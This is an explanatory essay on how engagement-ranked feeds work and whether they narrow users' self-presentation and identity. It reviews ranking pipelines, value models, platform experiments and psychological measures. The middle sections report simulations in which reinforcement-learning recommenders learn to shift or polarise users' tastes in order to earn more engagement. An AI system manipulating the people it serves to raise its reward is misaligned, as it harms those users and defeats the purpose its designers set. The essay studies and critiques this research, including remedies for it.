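# How engagement-ranked feeds shape what people post and how they see themselves

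## How feeds are ranked, and what self-presentation and identity mean

An engagement-ranked feed orders posts or videos by how likely the platform predicts a particular user is to like, comment on, share or keep watching each one. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X (formerly Twitter) all run such feeds. The older format, which some of them still offer, lists posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. Under engagement ranking, two friends who follow the same accounts can open the app at the same moment and see different feeds, because the order depends on each person's past behavior on the app.

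Online bookshops and film libraries also make recommendations, but social media users post the photographs, opinions, jokes and details of their lives that are recommended to others. The system that selects what they see also affects whether their own posts reach an audience. This raises the question of whether ranking changes what people post, seek and value about themselves, and whether it narrows their sense of who they are. Answering it requires understanding how feeds are ranked and distinguishing the several things "identity" can mean, since they can change separately.

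### From millions of posts to one screen

Platforms keep much of their code secret, but their designs have a lot in common. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes a typical system with four stages: moderation, candidate generation, ranking and re-ranking. It draws on company blog posts, employees' papers, journalism and leaked documents. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's one-page guide, *Recommender Systems 101* (2025), lists the same four stages.

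Moderation removes content the platform does not allow. Automated filters scan for nudity, hate speech, health misinformation and the like, and the platform either drops what they flag from the pool or marks it to be ranked lower later. This stage typically runs once for everybody, while the other three depend on who is viewing the feed.

Candidate generation then cuts the pool, which may still hold millions of items, to those the user might plausibly care about. Thorburn and colleagues put the typical number at about 500. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026), which traced X's recommender through the code the company released in 2025, reports about 1,700. Speed matters more than precision at this stage, so platforms use a cruder method than the final ranking model. The notes to X's 2026 code describe how it finds posts from accounts a user does not follow (X, 2026). One network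 turns the user's history of likes, replies and shares into a list of numbers, and another turns each post into a list of the same length. The system multiplies the user's list by each post's list, entry by entry, adds the results, and fetches the posts with the largest totals.

That list of numbers and the history behind it are an example of a profile, a model of the user that the platform builds from recorded behaviour.

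Ranking gives every candidate post a score and sorts by it. Each post is scored without regard to the others, so ten near-copies of the same joke can fill the top ten places. Re-ranking breaks up such runs. Instagram's Explore page penalises successive posts from one author, X lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly, and YouTube has experimented with a cap on how many similar videos can appear close together. The motive is partly commercial. The Knight-Georgetown guide explains that a monotonous feed may hold attention for a while but make people like the platform less in the long run. Re-ranking therefore limits how narrow a feed becomes, but only to a degree, because a rule about repeated authors still allows five posts in a row from different rock climbers.

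### The value model

The score comes from a formula that some platforms call a value model. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, a philosophical article on recommendation and authenticity, quotes a simplified version from Thorburn and colleagues:

Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

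Pr(like) is the predicted probability that this user will like this item, and likewise for comments and shares. Dwell time is how long the user lingers on it. The last three terms estimate what sort of item it is and lower its score for bad quality. Thorburn and colleagues say flatly that "no real platform optimizes solely for engagement". Writers in Lawfare, several of whom work on policy at Instagram, make the same point and add that ranking also uses recency and users' answers to surveys. The Lawfare writers have an obvious interest in the matter, but Thorburn and colleagues reached the same conclusion from public documents.

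To see what the weights do, take two posts and count only likes, comments and shares.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Chance of a share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.20 + 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.36 |
| Post B | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.10 + 0.24 + 0.30 = 0.64 |

The feed ranks post B above post A, although out of a thousand such users, 200 would like A and only 100 would like B. The share term raises B's score the most, since three shares per hundred viewings add as much as thirty likes.

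If the platform instead gave comments the same weight as likes and ignored shares, A would score 0.22 and B 0.18. The order would flip even though people's likely reactions hadn't changed. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, similarly distinguish the probabilities, which are forecasts, from the weights, which are the platform's judgement of what each reaction is worth. The quality terms can also flip the order. With the original weights, a one-in-twenty chance that B is clickbait would lower its score by 0.50, to 0.14.

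X has published the weights it uses to rank posts. In 2023, they were 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like, so one reply counted as much as 27 likes. X released new weights in August 2026 and kept the weighted sum. Li and Gao report that the weight of a reply fell to 5.0. Copying a post's link now counted 40 times as much as a like, according to a Russian news report on the release (Antipov, 2026, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*).

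Bekavac and Mayer mention a genre of blog posts that search X's code for ways to reach more people. These bloggers may be reading too much into single numbers. Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 algorithm, ran it on posts about the 2024 US election and then swapped in the 2026 weights for replies and quotes. The order of the posts barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.995 between old and new, where 1 means no change. Posts A and B were invented to differ sharply, but real posts that attract replies probably attract likes too.

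Other parts of the system remain harder to see. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the 2025 code relied on a model, list or setting that X had not released, and the components that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. The August 2026 release supplied working weights and filtering code, so outsiders can now examine more of X's system. In most research on platforms, researchers still have to infer how a feed works from its output.

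The system bases its forecasts mainly on what a user has done before, Brown explains, though age, location and social ties also contribute. It estimates how people with a similar history reacted to similar posts. The resulting groups need not match any that people recognise, and having bought the same novelty sweater may predict more than being the same age. The history also doesn't show why people acted as they did. Someone who lingers over a video in delight, someone who lingers in disgust and someone interrupted by their spouse all leave the same record. A profile can therefore predict a person's clicks rather well without containing anything that the person would call a trait.

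### What a person sees, and who sees them

Ranking acts on a person twice. It chooses what they see, and it chooses how many people see what they post.

The more familiar effect of a ranked feed is on what users see. A user watches some of what the feed offers, the platform adds this to the user's profile, and the profile shapes the next batch of candidates. People who worry about feeds narrowing to one interest usually have this loop in mind.

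Ranking also affects the people who post, and this may matter more for self-presentation than its effect on viewers. If a thousand users each have room for one more item and the feed shows them post B instead of post A, B's author gets a thousand views and can expect about a hundred likes, eighty comments and thirty shares. A's author gets nothing, and may not be able to tell whether people saw the post and ignored it or never saw it. A person's audience response is the likes, comments, shares and views that their own posts receive, and ranking affects it before anyone has reacted.

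An experiment at Twitter shows how much ranking can affect the reactions people get to their posts. *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) reports that Twitter chose 1.6 million users at random and multiplied the relevance scores of their posts by 16 for two weeks in September 2021. It left the scores of 3.2 million other users' posts unchanged. Users could see the reactions to their posts but not how often Twitter had shown those posts. Users with the boost received an average of 724 likes, reposts and replies, compared with 269 for the rest.

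The median, however, was 8 in both groups. Even at the 75th percentile the difference was only 46 against 40, so a small number of accounts must have received most of the gain. The typical participant had about a hundred followers, and a higher score presumably does little for a post that few people would see anyway. The average therefore overstates the effect of ranking on the number of reactions most people received in that fortnight.

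Mummalaneni and colleagues also point out that boosting everyone would achieve nothing, since multiplying every score by 16 leaves the order unchanged. People who post are competing for places in the feed, so how many people see a post depends partly on what everyone else posts the same day.

The two effects also act on the same person, who sees other people's successful posts and the counts underneath, and may try something similar. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* describes users, creators and platform designers as all adapting to what emerges from the system.

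### Self-presentation and self-concept

Self-presentation is what people choose to show others about themselves. The sociologist Erving Goffman popularised the term, and his book *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1959) compares ordinary social life to theatre. A waiter can be smooth and deferential in the dining room and sarcastic in the kitchen without lying in either place. People show different sides of themselves to different audiences, and much of social skill is keeping those audiences apart.

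Self-presentation on social media mostly means posting, and ranking complicates it in a way Goffman had no reason to consider. A waiter knows whether he is in the kitchen or in front of diners, but someone who posts to a ranked feed performs before the audience has been chosen. A value model then assembles that audience from people likely to react, and the poster learns about them mainly through their responses.

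A person's self-concept is the set of traits, roles, beliefs and values they consider their own. It may include much that they never show anyone. Psychologists measure several of its properties, two of which matter here.

Self-concept clarity is how definite, consistent and stable a person's self-concept is. The psychologist Jennifer Campbell and her colleagues introduced the standard scale in the 1990s, with twelve statements that people agree or disagree with. Agreeing that your description of your own personality might differ from day to day, for example, lowers your score. Yang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *The Developmental Trajectory and Influencing Factors of Self-Concept Clarity in Chinese Adolescents*, gave a revised version to 3,010 students aged 12 to 23, three times over half a year. The share in the clearest of three groups rose from 14 to 29 per cent, and the share in the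 least clear group fell from 25 to 11 per cent, though nobody had altered the students' feeds. Because clarity can shift a good deal over six months of adolescence for other reasons, a study of feeds and clarity in young people needs a comparison group to show any effect of feeds.

Self-complexity is how many distinct aspects a person's self-concept has. It is the closest existing measure of a broad or narrow identity. Patricia Linville, the psychologist who developed it in the 1980s, gave people 33 cards with a trait on each and asked them to sort the cards into piles, one pile for each aspect of themselves or their lives. The same trait could go into several piles. Linville then computed

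H = log₂ n − (1/n) Σ nᵢ log₂ nᵢ

where n is the number of cards and nᵢ is the number of cards that share one particular combination of piles. Someone who puts all 33 cards in a single pile scores 0. So does someone who makes two piles, "at work" and "at home", and gives them exactly the same traits, because the second pile adds no distinction. Two separate piles of 16 and 17 cards score about 1.

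However, H can rise when two aspects overlap. If 11 cards go only in the first pile, 11 only in the second and 11 in both, H rises to 1.58. A high score therefore does not always mean the well-separated aspects that the definition requires, and small differences in H deserve some suspicion.

A self-concept can also be clear without being complex. Someone who identifies only as a violinist can be as certain of who they are as someone who identifies as a parent, an engineer, a Methodist and a footballer. A person whose identity narrowed might even feel clearer about it afterwards. A finding that heavy users of a platform have clear self-concepts would therefore not show whether those self-concepts are complex.

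### Four things that can narrow

"Narrowing" means a fall in the variety of something, which could be the profile, what a person watches, what they post, or their self-concept. The term is unclear unless the writer says which. Ilse, a hypothetical user, is a 34-year-old nurse who climbs at weekends, plays the accordion in a folk band and argues about local politics. She watches videos about all of these and posts about most of them.

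The platform's profile of her could narrow without any change in what she watches overall. Suppose she starts watching music and politics on the living-room television, under her husband's account, and keeps her phone for climbing. The history on her phone account would fill up with climbing until the platform's model of her contained little else.

What she watches could narrow while her profile stays broad. During the two weeks of the climbing world championships, almost everything at the top of her feed comes from the competition, and she enjoys watching it. Her record still includes years of accordion music and council meetings, and both return to her feed after the finals.

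Her climbing clips get two hundred likes each and the band's recordings get six, and after some months she posts only the climbing. She still plays every Thursday, still watches other accordionists, and would describe herself to a stranger as she would have a year ago. Her self-presentation has narrowed, at least online, and newer followers would be surprised to hear about the band.

Finally, suppose none of that happens, but her band breaks up, a run of bad shifts puts her off nursing, and she comes to think of herself as a climber who happens to have a job. She keeps watching and posting the same mixture as before out of habit. Her score on Linville's card sort might well drop, but the feed would not have caused the change, and the platform's logs would contain no sign of it.

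Researchers need different methods to study ranking, self-presentation and identity. In an audit, they test a platform from outside with automated accounts that act out an assigned interest. This can show how quickly the platform's recommendations narrow to that interest, but an automated account has no self-concept. Viewing logs and posting histories record behaviour, but researchers have to ask Ilse how she thinks of herself.

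Evidence for one of the four, however easy to collect, does not establish the others. A feed that is nine-tenths climbing, for example, does not prove that a person's identity has shrunk. The four may well be connected, and years of posting about one thing could plausibly change how a person thinks of themselves, but that connection needs testing. A narrower feed is also not necessarily a harm, since Ilse might have given up politics on purpose and be glad of the quiet.

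### Three views

One view is that feeds narrow the self, because ranking keeps showing people what they have already reacted to, rewards them for posting more of what goes down well, and may even benefit from changing what they want. Another is that feeds mostly reflect their users, who already differed from one another and chose different things to watch, follow and post. Brown defends a third view, with reservations about how opaque the systems are, that feeds help people discover who they are by showing them interests and communities that prompt new questions about themselves.

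## The case that feeds narrow the self

According to the argument that feeds narrow the self, an engagement-ranked feed favours whichever of a person's interests draws the most engagement. The person reacts to what the feed shows them, and the platform retrains its model on those reactions, which makes the favoured interest look stronger. After many rounds, the feed presents a simple, consistent picture of the person, and they come to recognise themselves in it.

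All of this could happen without anyone at the platform intending it. But the early steps are about the profile and what a person watches, and only the last is about self-concept. Most of the formal work addresses a further claim between them, that people's tastes come to follow their feeds.

### Running and painting

Suppose that a user, Mira, engages with 30 per cent of the running videos she sees and 25 per cent of the painting videos, and that the platform estimates both rates correctly. If it ranks by predicted engagement alone and has plenty of running videos, they will fill all ten places in her feed. Mira will engage with three of them on average. Five videos of each kind would have brought 2.75 engagements, so this ranking removes an interest almost as strong as running for an average gain of a quarter of an engagement per ten videos.

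The feed now collects no new data on painting. If Mira takes up watercolours in the spring and would engage with 40 per cent of painting videos, her feed gives her no chance to show it. Early bad luck can have the same effect. Suppose her true rate for painting had been 35 per cent all along, but the feed estimated 25 per cent because she happened to like five of the twenty painting videos it showed her. A result of five or fewer would turn up about one time in four. The feed would then have settled on the wrong favourite, and showing her more running videos would never correct the mistake.

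Real feeds are less extreme than this. Re-ranking breaks up long runs, and a platform can occasionally show videos just to learn how people react, which engineers call exploration. Mira can also search for painting. All three weaken the loop but don't remove the pull towards the higher score.

### A narrow profile or a faded interest

After six months without painting videos, Mira might still engage with a quarter of them if any appeared. Her profile and viewing would then have narrowed while her interest in painting videos stayed the same. Or her interest might have faded, and she would now engage with only a tenth. The platform's logs would look the same in both cases, because they contain six months of running videos. To tell which had happened, someone would have to put painting videos back in her feed or ask her.

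A lower rate still wouldn't prove that the feed was responsible, since people drop hobbies for other reasons. It also wouldn't show a change in self-concept, since Mira might still think of herself as a painter.

One platform came close to running this test by accident. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a campaign on one of China's largest short-video apps, for which 28 celebrities recorded clips telling viewers to go to bed. For about a week in spring 2022, the platform raised the clips' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users, ending the boost for each user once one clip had appeared. Late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent and total use by 2.18 per cent, and use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

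Luo and colleagues think the platform had been showing some people less celebrity content than they would have liked. Because it showed them so little, it collected few signals of their interest, and those were too weak to change its policy. The bedtime clips produced new reactions, and the system then gave more weight to related videos. If Luo and colleagues are right, these people resembled the Mira who still likes painting, because their interest had survived a feed that mostly left it out.

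The experiment supports the retraining step, because what the platform showed affected what it could learn. It also suggests that a little exposure can reopen the loop. But the effect is surprisingly large, given that the campaign gave each person at most one boosted clip and only 18 per cent of the treatment group received any reminder. The platform may also never have detected these users' interest in celebrities, in which case it had not stopped serving an interest it once served.

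### How tastes could follow the feed

A preference shift is a change in what a user wants that is caused by what the recommender showed. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, give a simple model of one. Let x be a user's interest in a topic, from 0 to 1, and let r be the stance of the item the feed shows, where 1 is wholly favourable to the topic and 0 wholly unfavourable. After each item,

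new x = (1 − α)x + αr

where α sets how far a single item moves the user. The feed shows r = 1 to everyone whose interest is above one half and r = 0 to everyone else.

With α = 0.1, two users who start at 0.55 and 0.45 reach 0.84 and 0.16 after ten items. They move this far apart even though the feed only matches each item to the user's current taste. Mixing in random items keeps interests away from the extremes but reduces engagement somewhat. In the model, people engage only with what suits them, but De Pasquale and colleagues point out that people also engage with things that offend or enrage them.

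In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, Dean and Morgenstern (2022) represent a user's taste and each video as directions in space. The closer the two directions, the more the user likes the video, on a scale from −1 to 1. Watching a video they like turns the user's taste towards it, and watching one they dislike turns it away. With a step size of 0.1, a user whose liking for a video starts at 0.3 reaches 0.90 after watching it twenty times. A recommender in this model needs to know little about what people like, because it can pick any video they like even slightly and repeat it until they like it a lot.

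That is also a good reason to doubt the model, at least for single videos. Most people who see a clip twenty times are sick of it, and Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that people get bored of similar recommendations. The model is more plausible for topics, since each video is new.

An earlier simulation helps separate the feed's effect from the user's. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019), by Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, a simulated user's interest in an item rose or fell by a small fixed amount each time the item appeared, depending on whether the user clicked. The system showed five items at a time. Under four of the five ranking methods, the items shown and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the same five. The fifth method chose items at random, and interests still drifted to extremes, but slowly. In a model like this, the assumptions about the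 user's psychology determine where their interests end up, and the ranking method mostly affects how fast they get there.

### When moving the user pays

In the models so far, drift is a by-product. A more worrying argument holds that a system which counts engagement over many steps can score higher by changing its users. Write θₜ for the user's tastes at step t, aₜ for what the system shows, and R(θₜ, aₜ) for the engagement that results. The system maximises

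R(θ₀, a₀) + R(θ₁, a₁) + … + R(θ_H₋₁, a_H₋₁)

where H, the horizon, is the number of steps that count. The next tastes, θₜ₊₁, depend on both θₜ and aₜ. Each term uses whatever tastes the user has at that moment, so the sum contains no charge for having altered them. If other tastes would bring more engagement than the present ones, and the cost of getting the user there is small enough, the highest-scoring policy moves the user.

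Suppose Mira engages with only 10 per cent of videos about celebrity feuds, but would engage with 50 per cent after seeing twenty of them. A hundred running videos would bring 30 engagements, while a hundred feud videos would bring 42, with 2 from the first twenty and 40 from the remaining eighty. A ranker that counts engagement over all hundred videos does better by showing her feuds, provided it has learned from other users that people engage more with feud videos after seeing several. A ranker that counts only the next video chooses running every time.

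Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that some tastes are easier to satisfy, either because more content exists for them or because enthusiasts click more than people with mild preferences. They tested the argument on simulated users whose tastes were points on a circle, all starting near one point. Users chose more predictably at two other places, so a recommender could get more engagement from them there. At each step, the users adjusted their tastes, partly to suit what they expected the feed to offer.

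The table gives total engagement averaged over 1,000 simulated runs. The first column of figures measures users' choices against their tastes at the time, the second against the tastes they started with, and the third against the tastes they would have developed under a random feed.

| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Starting tastes | Tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
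| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system got the most engagement by leading users to things their earlier selves would, on balance, have slightly disliked. A platform that measured only engagement would have considered this a success.

Carroll and colleagues proposed the penalty in the last row as a remedy. A model trained on logs of what people saw and chose infers their tastes and predicts how those tastes would change under a recommender that the platform has not yet launched. The platform can then train the recommender to score well by all three standards in the table at once, so that a video users would enjoy only if their tastes changed scores lower.

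The model recovered the simulated users' tastes well enough to rank the recommenders correctly, but it overrated the worst of them. When Carroll and colleagues trained an unpenalised long-horizon system entirely on predicted users, the model estimated its combined score at 7.17, while the true figure was 3.36. The penalty also reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but it is a 30 per cent drop, which few platforms would accept voluntarily.

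Deciding which changes to penalise is also difficult. The random feed is meant to show how tastes would have developed "naturally", but no one's tastes develop by watching random videos. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that people welcome some of the changes that recommendations cause. One of the two, for example, dislikes mushrooms but would prefer to like them. A penalty on every departure from a baseline would block that change along with unwelcome ones, and Ashton and Franklin argue that we can distinguish the two only by knowing people's preferences about their own preferences.

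In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) later compared eight possible objectives for systems whose users change, including one built on the 2022 idea of natural shifts. Each objective either could reward unwanted influence or was so cautious that the best policy was often to do nothing. The natural-shifts objective also does not reward helping people improve on the course they were already taking.

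### User tampering, and users built to change

The other well-known simulation of the period is about politics. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, first circulated in 2021, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) trained a system to make thirty recommendations in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Each simulated user started with a set chance of clicking on items from each source. A strongly left-wing user, for example, at first clicked on 40 per cent of left-wing items and 10 per cent of the others. Whenever users saw an item from the opposing side, they became more likely to click on items from their own.

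The system learned a three-part routine for left-wing users. For roughly the first quarter of the sequence, it showed centrist and left-wing items, which revealed the type of user. It then showed mostly right-wing items, which got few clicks but hardened these users' views. For the second half, it showed left-wing items, which they clicked on. Right-wing users got the same routine with left and right swapped, and centrists, whom the system could not polarise, got mostly centrist items.

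Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it learned to recommend something it would not have learned to recommend if recommendations didn't affect users' tastes. The definition is useful because it doesn't require guessing what a program intends.

The tampering seems to have gained very little. A crude alternative, which recommended ten items at random and then stuck to the source with the best record, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans think this makes the result more troubling, because the system kept arriving at the polarising routine when a harmless one was nearly as good. It is also reassuring, because a platform in that position could forbid the routine and lose hardly any engagement.

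The obvious objection to all of these simulations is that the researchers designed the simulated users to change. Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into theirs, based on studies in which exposure to opposing views had hardened people's opinions. Carroll and colleagues say they designed their 2022 experiment to reward manipulation. Such work can show that an ordinary learning algorithm will find and exploit a weakness in its users if one exists, but not whether real people have that weakness or how badly. Carroll and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that researchers had yet to measure how much unwanted influence occurs in practice.

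Other assumptions about users give different results. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who sometimes ignore recommendations on purpose, to keep their tastes from drifting. Someone might, for example, scroll past a tempting video to avoid a month of similar ones. In the model, recommendations stop directly affecting such a user's opinion in the long run.

### Rankers that look one step ahead

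A second objection is that most rankers don't plan. The value model in the previous section doesn't count what the user might click on next month. Moving Mira towards celebrity feuds would reduce her engagement now, and such a ranker wouldn't factor in any later increase.

One-step rankers can change people even though, as the objection shows, they aren't rewarded for doing so. The ranker in De Pasquale and colleagues' model looks one step ahead and still drives two similar users apart. In the 2022 simulation, the one-step system's choices scored 5.71 by users' tastes at the time but only 1.99 by their initial tastes, so those users' tastes had also changed a lot.

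Selecting among recommenders can also bring back the reward for changing users. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) trained several short-sighted recommenders side by side on simulated users. At intervals they replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. Recommenders that happened to have made their users easier to predict did better at the next comparison, so they were more likely to be copied. Users' interests then drifted earlier, faster and further than without the selection. Krueger and colleagues stress that some drift was present "by construction" and that they were testing whether selection increased it. A company that runs several versions of its ranker for months and keeps the one with the best engagement may be applying much the same selection by hand.

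A longer horizon can give a system reason to change users' tastes, but it can also discourage clickbait. Carroll and colleagues proved in 2024, for a simple case with two possible sets of tastes and an irreversible change between them, that a long enough horizon always makes the change worthwhile for the system if the user would bring in more engagement on average afterward. The same paper gives clickbait as an example of the opposite effect. A misleading headline wins the next click but makes the reader trust the feed less. A system that counts only the next click will always choose that headline, while one that counts the following weeks has reason to avoid it.

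Current platforms seem to lie somewhere between the two. De Pasquale and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that recommenders based on reinforcement learning remain largely experimental. But simpler methods can also factor in later effects. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a system in use at Pinterest that predicts longer-term results of each recommendation, such as a deeper session, and weighs them against immediate engagement. One of its rewards is for a user starting to use Pinterest for something outside their established interests. In Pinterest's experiments, the rewards improved engagement and retention.

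A system like that might put painting back in Mira's feed or introduce her to pottery. Longer horizons could therefore work against narrowing, if people with several reasons to open an app keep coming back to it. If Mira acquired a taste for pottery this way, her preferences would still have shifted, but her interests would be broader.

### From tastes to identity

Even a real and lasting change in Mira's tastes would not by itself mean that her self had narrowed. Machidon (2025) argues in *Beyond Algorethics* that recommender systems inherently reduce a person's identity to a profile of past behaviour, social connections and demographic facts. In this account, the person becomes a function that takes in data and returns a recommendation. The danger is that this reinforces old patterns and limits personal growth.

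This is a fair description of profiles, but every record leaves out most of a person, and that alone does not narrow them. A library's list of loans, for example, does not narrow the borrower. Any harm must come from the profile continuing to steer the person's behaviour or from the person adopting it as a self-description. The steering is the feedback loop discussed earlier, and the evidence for it has the same gaps.

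In the fourth step of the chain, people adopt the profile. *The algorithmic self*, an article from 2025, gives the example of Spotify Wrapped, the music service's annual summary of what each listener played. Many listeners await it as though Spotify knew them better than they know themselves. The article concludes from such cases that algorithms have gone from reflecting people to shaping who they are. Enjoying an annual summary is weak evidence for that, since people also enjoy horoscopes without reorganising their lives around them.

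A feed can also be accurate about someone without making them feel recognised. *Algorithmic fandom in the age of AI*, an October 2026 study of sports fans, uses the term "algorithmic identity mirroring" for how far people feel that a feed reflects something meaningful about them. Mira might watch ten well-chosen running videos a day and still see them only as something to look at on the bus. The study also treats mirroring as a possible way for fans to connect what they see online with the rest of who they are, so a feed need not narrow people even when they recognise themselves in it.

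*The silent accumulation* (Šucha, 2026) gives the fullest statement of the fourth step. It compares everyday AI systems to pollutants that each do little harm but together do a good deal. Šucha calls the step "algorithmic identity capture", meaning that personalisation shrinks a person's sense of what they could be to what the algorithm predicts. Unusually for this literature, the paper sorts its claims by strength of evidence. It lists two findings as established: personalisation affects how people see themselves, and social media use correlates with distress about identity. It places capture one category lower, as a plausible mechanism, and treats as speculative the idea that years of exposure could weaken people's capacity to explore who they are.

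The correlation with distress is weak evidence about the effects of ranking, because people who are unsure of themselves may use social media more, and social media contains much besides a ranked feed. Šucha also says that finding no association between exposure to personalisation and the coherence of people's identities would count against the speculative hypothesis. Specifying a test is useful, but a narrow identity can be coherent, just as it can be clear. Self-complexity is closer to what the hypothesis is about, and researchers would need to compare it between people randomly assigned to different feeds.

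## The case that feeds mostly reflect their users

People join a platform with existing interests, friends and loyalties. On the view that feeds mostly reflect their users, ranking finds material that suits these faster than people could by searching. Feeds then differ because their users differ, so Ilse, who climbs, has a feed full of climbing posts.

Nick Clegg, then Facebook's vice-president for global affairs, put the company's case in *You and the Algorithm* (2021), complaining that critics portray users as "powerless victims" of manipulative machines. He called ranking a "dynamic partnership" and pointed out that a Facebook feed came mainly from friends, Pages and Groups that the user had chosen. That argument is weaker for TikTok, where most videos come from strangers. Calling ranking a partnership is also a more modest claim than saying that feeds mostly reflect their users, since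 both partners affect the result.

Academics outside the companies have reached similar conclusions. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) conclude that, at least since YouTube changed its recommender in 2019, what people watch there "mostly reflect[s] individual preferences".

### Differences that were already there

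The main argument for this view is selection, the idea that people who already differ choose different content, so the feed did not cause the difference. Suppose that just before a new video app comes out, researchers ask 200 people to list the roles and activities that matter to who they are. A year later, the researchers ask again and sort people by how much they used the app.

| | Average number listed before | Average number listed a year later |
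|---|---|---|
| 100 heavy users | 4 | 4 |
| 100 light users | 6 | 6 |
| Difference | 2 | 2 |

Heavy users listed a third fewer roles and activities in the second survey, but the difference was just as large before anyone had opened the app. Researchers who ran only the second survey might conclude that the app had caused it. Perhaps people with fewer commitments have more free evenings to spend on the app.

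A larger sample would measure the gap in listed roles between heavy and light users more precisely, but it wouldn't show what causes it. Adjusting for age or income helps if those explain the gap, but researchers can adjust only for differences they measured. Finding that the heaviest users list the fewest roles doesn't settle the cause either, because the same pattern would appear if people who already listed fewer roles chose to use feeds more.

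The table doesn't completely rule out an effect from the app, though. Without the app, the heavy users might have joined a choir and a football team and listed six things by the end of the year. To find out, the researchers would need to assign the app at random.

Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, collected something close to the data in the first column of that table for a real platform. They recruited 1,181 Americans, many of whom had answered questions about race and gender in a 2018 survey. In the second half of 2020, a browser extension recorded what YouTube recommended to them and what they watched. Most viewing of extremist channels, and of "alternative" channels that present discredited views as unfairly marginalised, came from a small group who had earlier shown high racial and gender resentment. These viewers often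 subscribed to the channels already or arrived through links on other sites. Only 3 per cent of participants who didn't subscribe to any such channel watched a video from one by following a recommendation.

This is good evidence that the recommender wasn't bringing in many new viewers in 2020, but weaker evidence about where the resentment came from, since people had been using YouTube for years before 2018. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the people most open to such videos may have been radicalised before the 2019 changes. Some of the subscriptions may also have started with a recommendation. Researchers can no longer measure what most adults were like before they had a feed.

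### Following the recommendations instead of the person

Viewing records also don't show what people would have watched without recommendations. Hosseinmardi and colleagues therefore compared real people with automated accounts. They gave four accounts the same history of 60 videos, copied from one person's viewing. The first account then watched that person's next 60 videos. The second always chose the top recommendation in the sidebar, the third chose from the sidebar at random, and the fourth chose from the homepage at random. The researchers repeated this with 125 histories, most of them from people who watched far-right channels.

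On average, the accounts that followed YouTube's recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the person had watched. The gap was largest for the people who watched the most far-right material. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* also reports that real viewers' political attitudes changed little.

In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to copying a moderate viewer. After about 30 videos, their sidebar recommendations looked like those of any moderate viewer, although a few far-right videos still appeared on the homepage after 90. The feed adjusted fairly quickly when the user changed, but the accounts got their moderate videos from the viewer they copied and didn't have to wait for YouTube to suggest any. Mira, whose feed had filled with running, would similarly have to find some painting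 videos herself before her feed could adjust.

These results have two limitations. Hosseinmardi and colleagues measured how partisan the videos were, which doesn't capture repetition, and a feed can move someone to the political centre by showing them thirty near-identical videos. They also treated the gap between a person's viewing and the recommendations as the person's own preference. If years of earlier recommendations helped form that preference, they attributed the feed's influence to the user.

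The same difficulty applies to entertainment. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) estimates that selection explains about half of the viewing gap between people to whom Netflix recommends a title and average users who don't get the recommendation.

### Recommendations as information

Some economists go further and argue that people narrow their own choices, and that recommendations counteract this. Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019), in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, start from the fact that nobody knows how much they will enjoy a film until they have seen it. Enjoying *John Wick* is a good sign that you will enjoy the sequel, but it tells you little about whether you would like a musical. So people tend to stay close to what they know. In the model, a person gives each unwatched film the score

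μ − ½γσ²

and picks the highest. Here μ is how much they expect to enjoy the film, σ² is the variance of that estimate (how unsure they are), and γ is how much they dislike risk.

Suppose Ilse has four films to choose from and no idea which she will like, so her estimate μ is 0 and the variance σ² is 1 for each. She tries a thriller and enjoys it, with a value of 0.5. Two of the remaining films resemble it, so her estimate for those rises to 0.25 and the variance falls to 0.75. The fourth film, a musical, has less in common with the thriller, so her estimate for it rises only to 0.125 and the variance falls only to 0.94. The two films that resemble the thriller now look both better and less risky to her than the musical.

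If she had disliked the thriller by the same amount, her estimates would have been −0.25 for the similar films and −0.125 for the musical. The musical would then look better but still be riskier, so if her γ were above 4/3, she would choose another film like the one she had just disliked.

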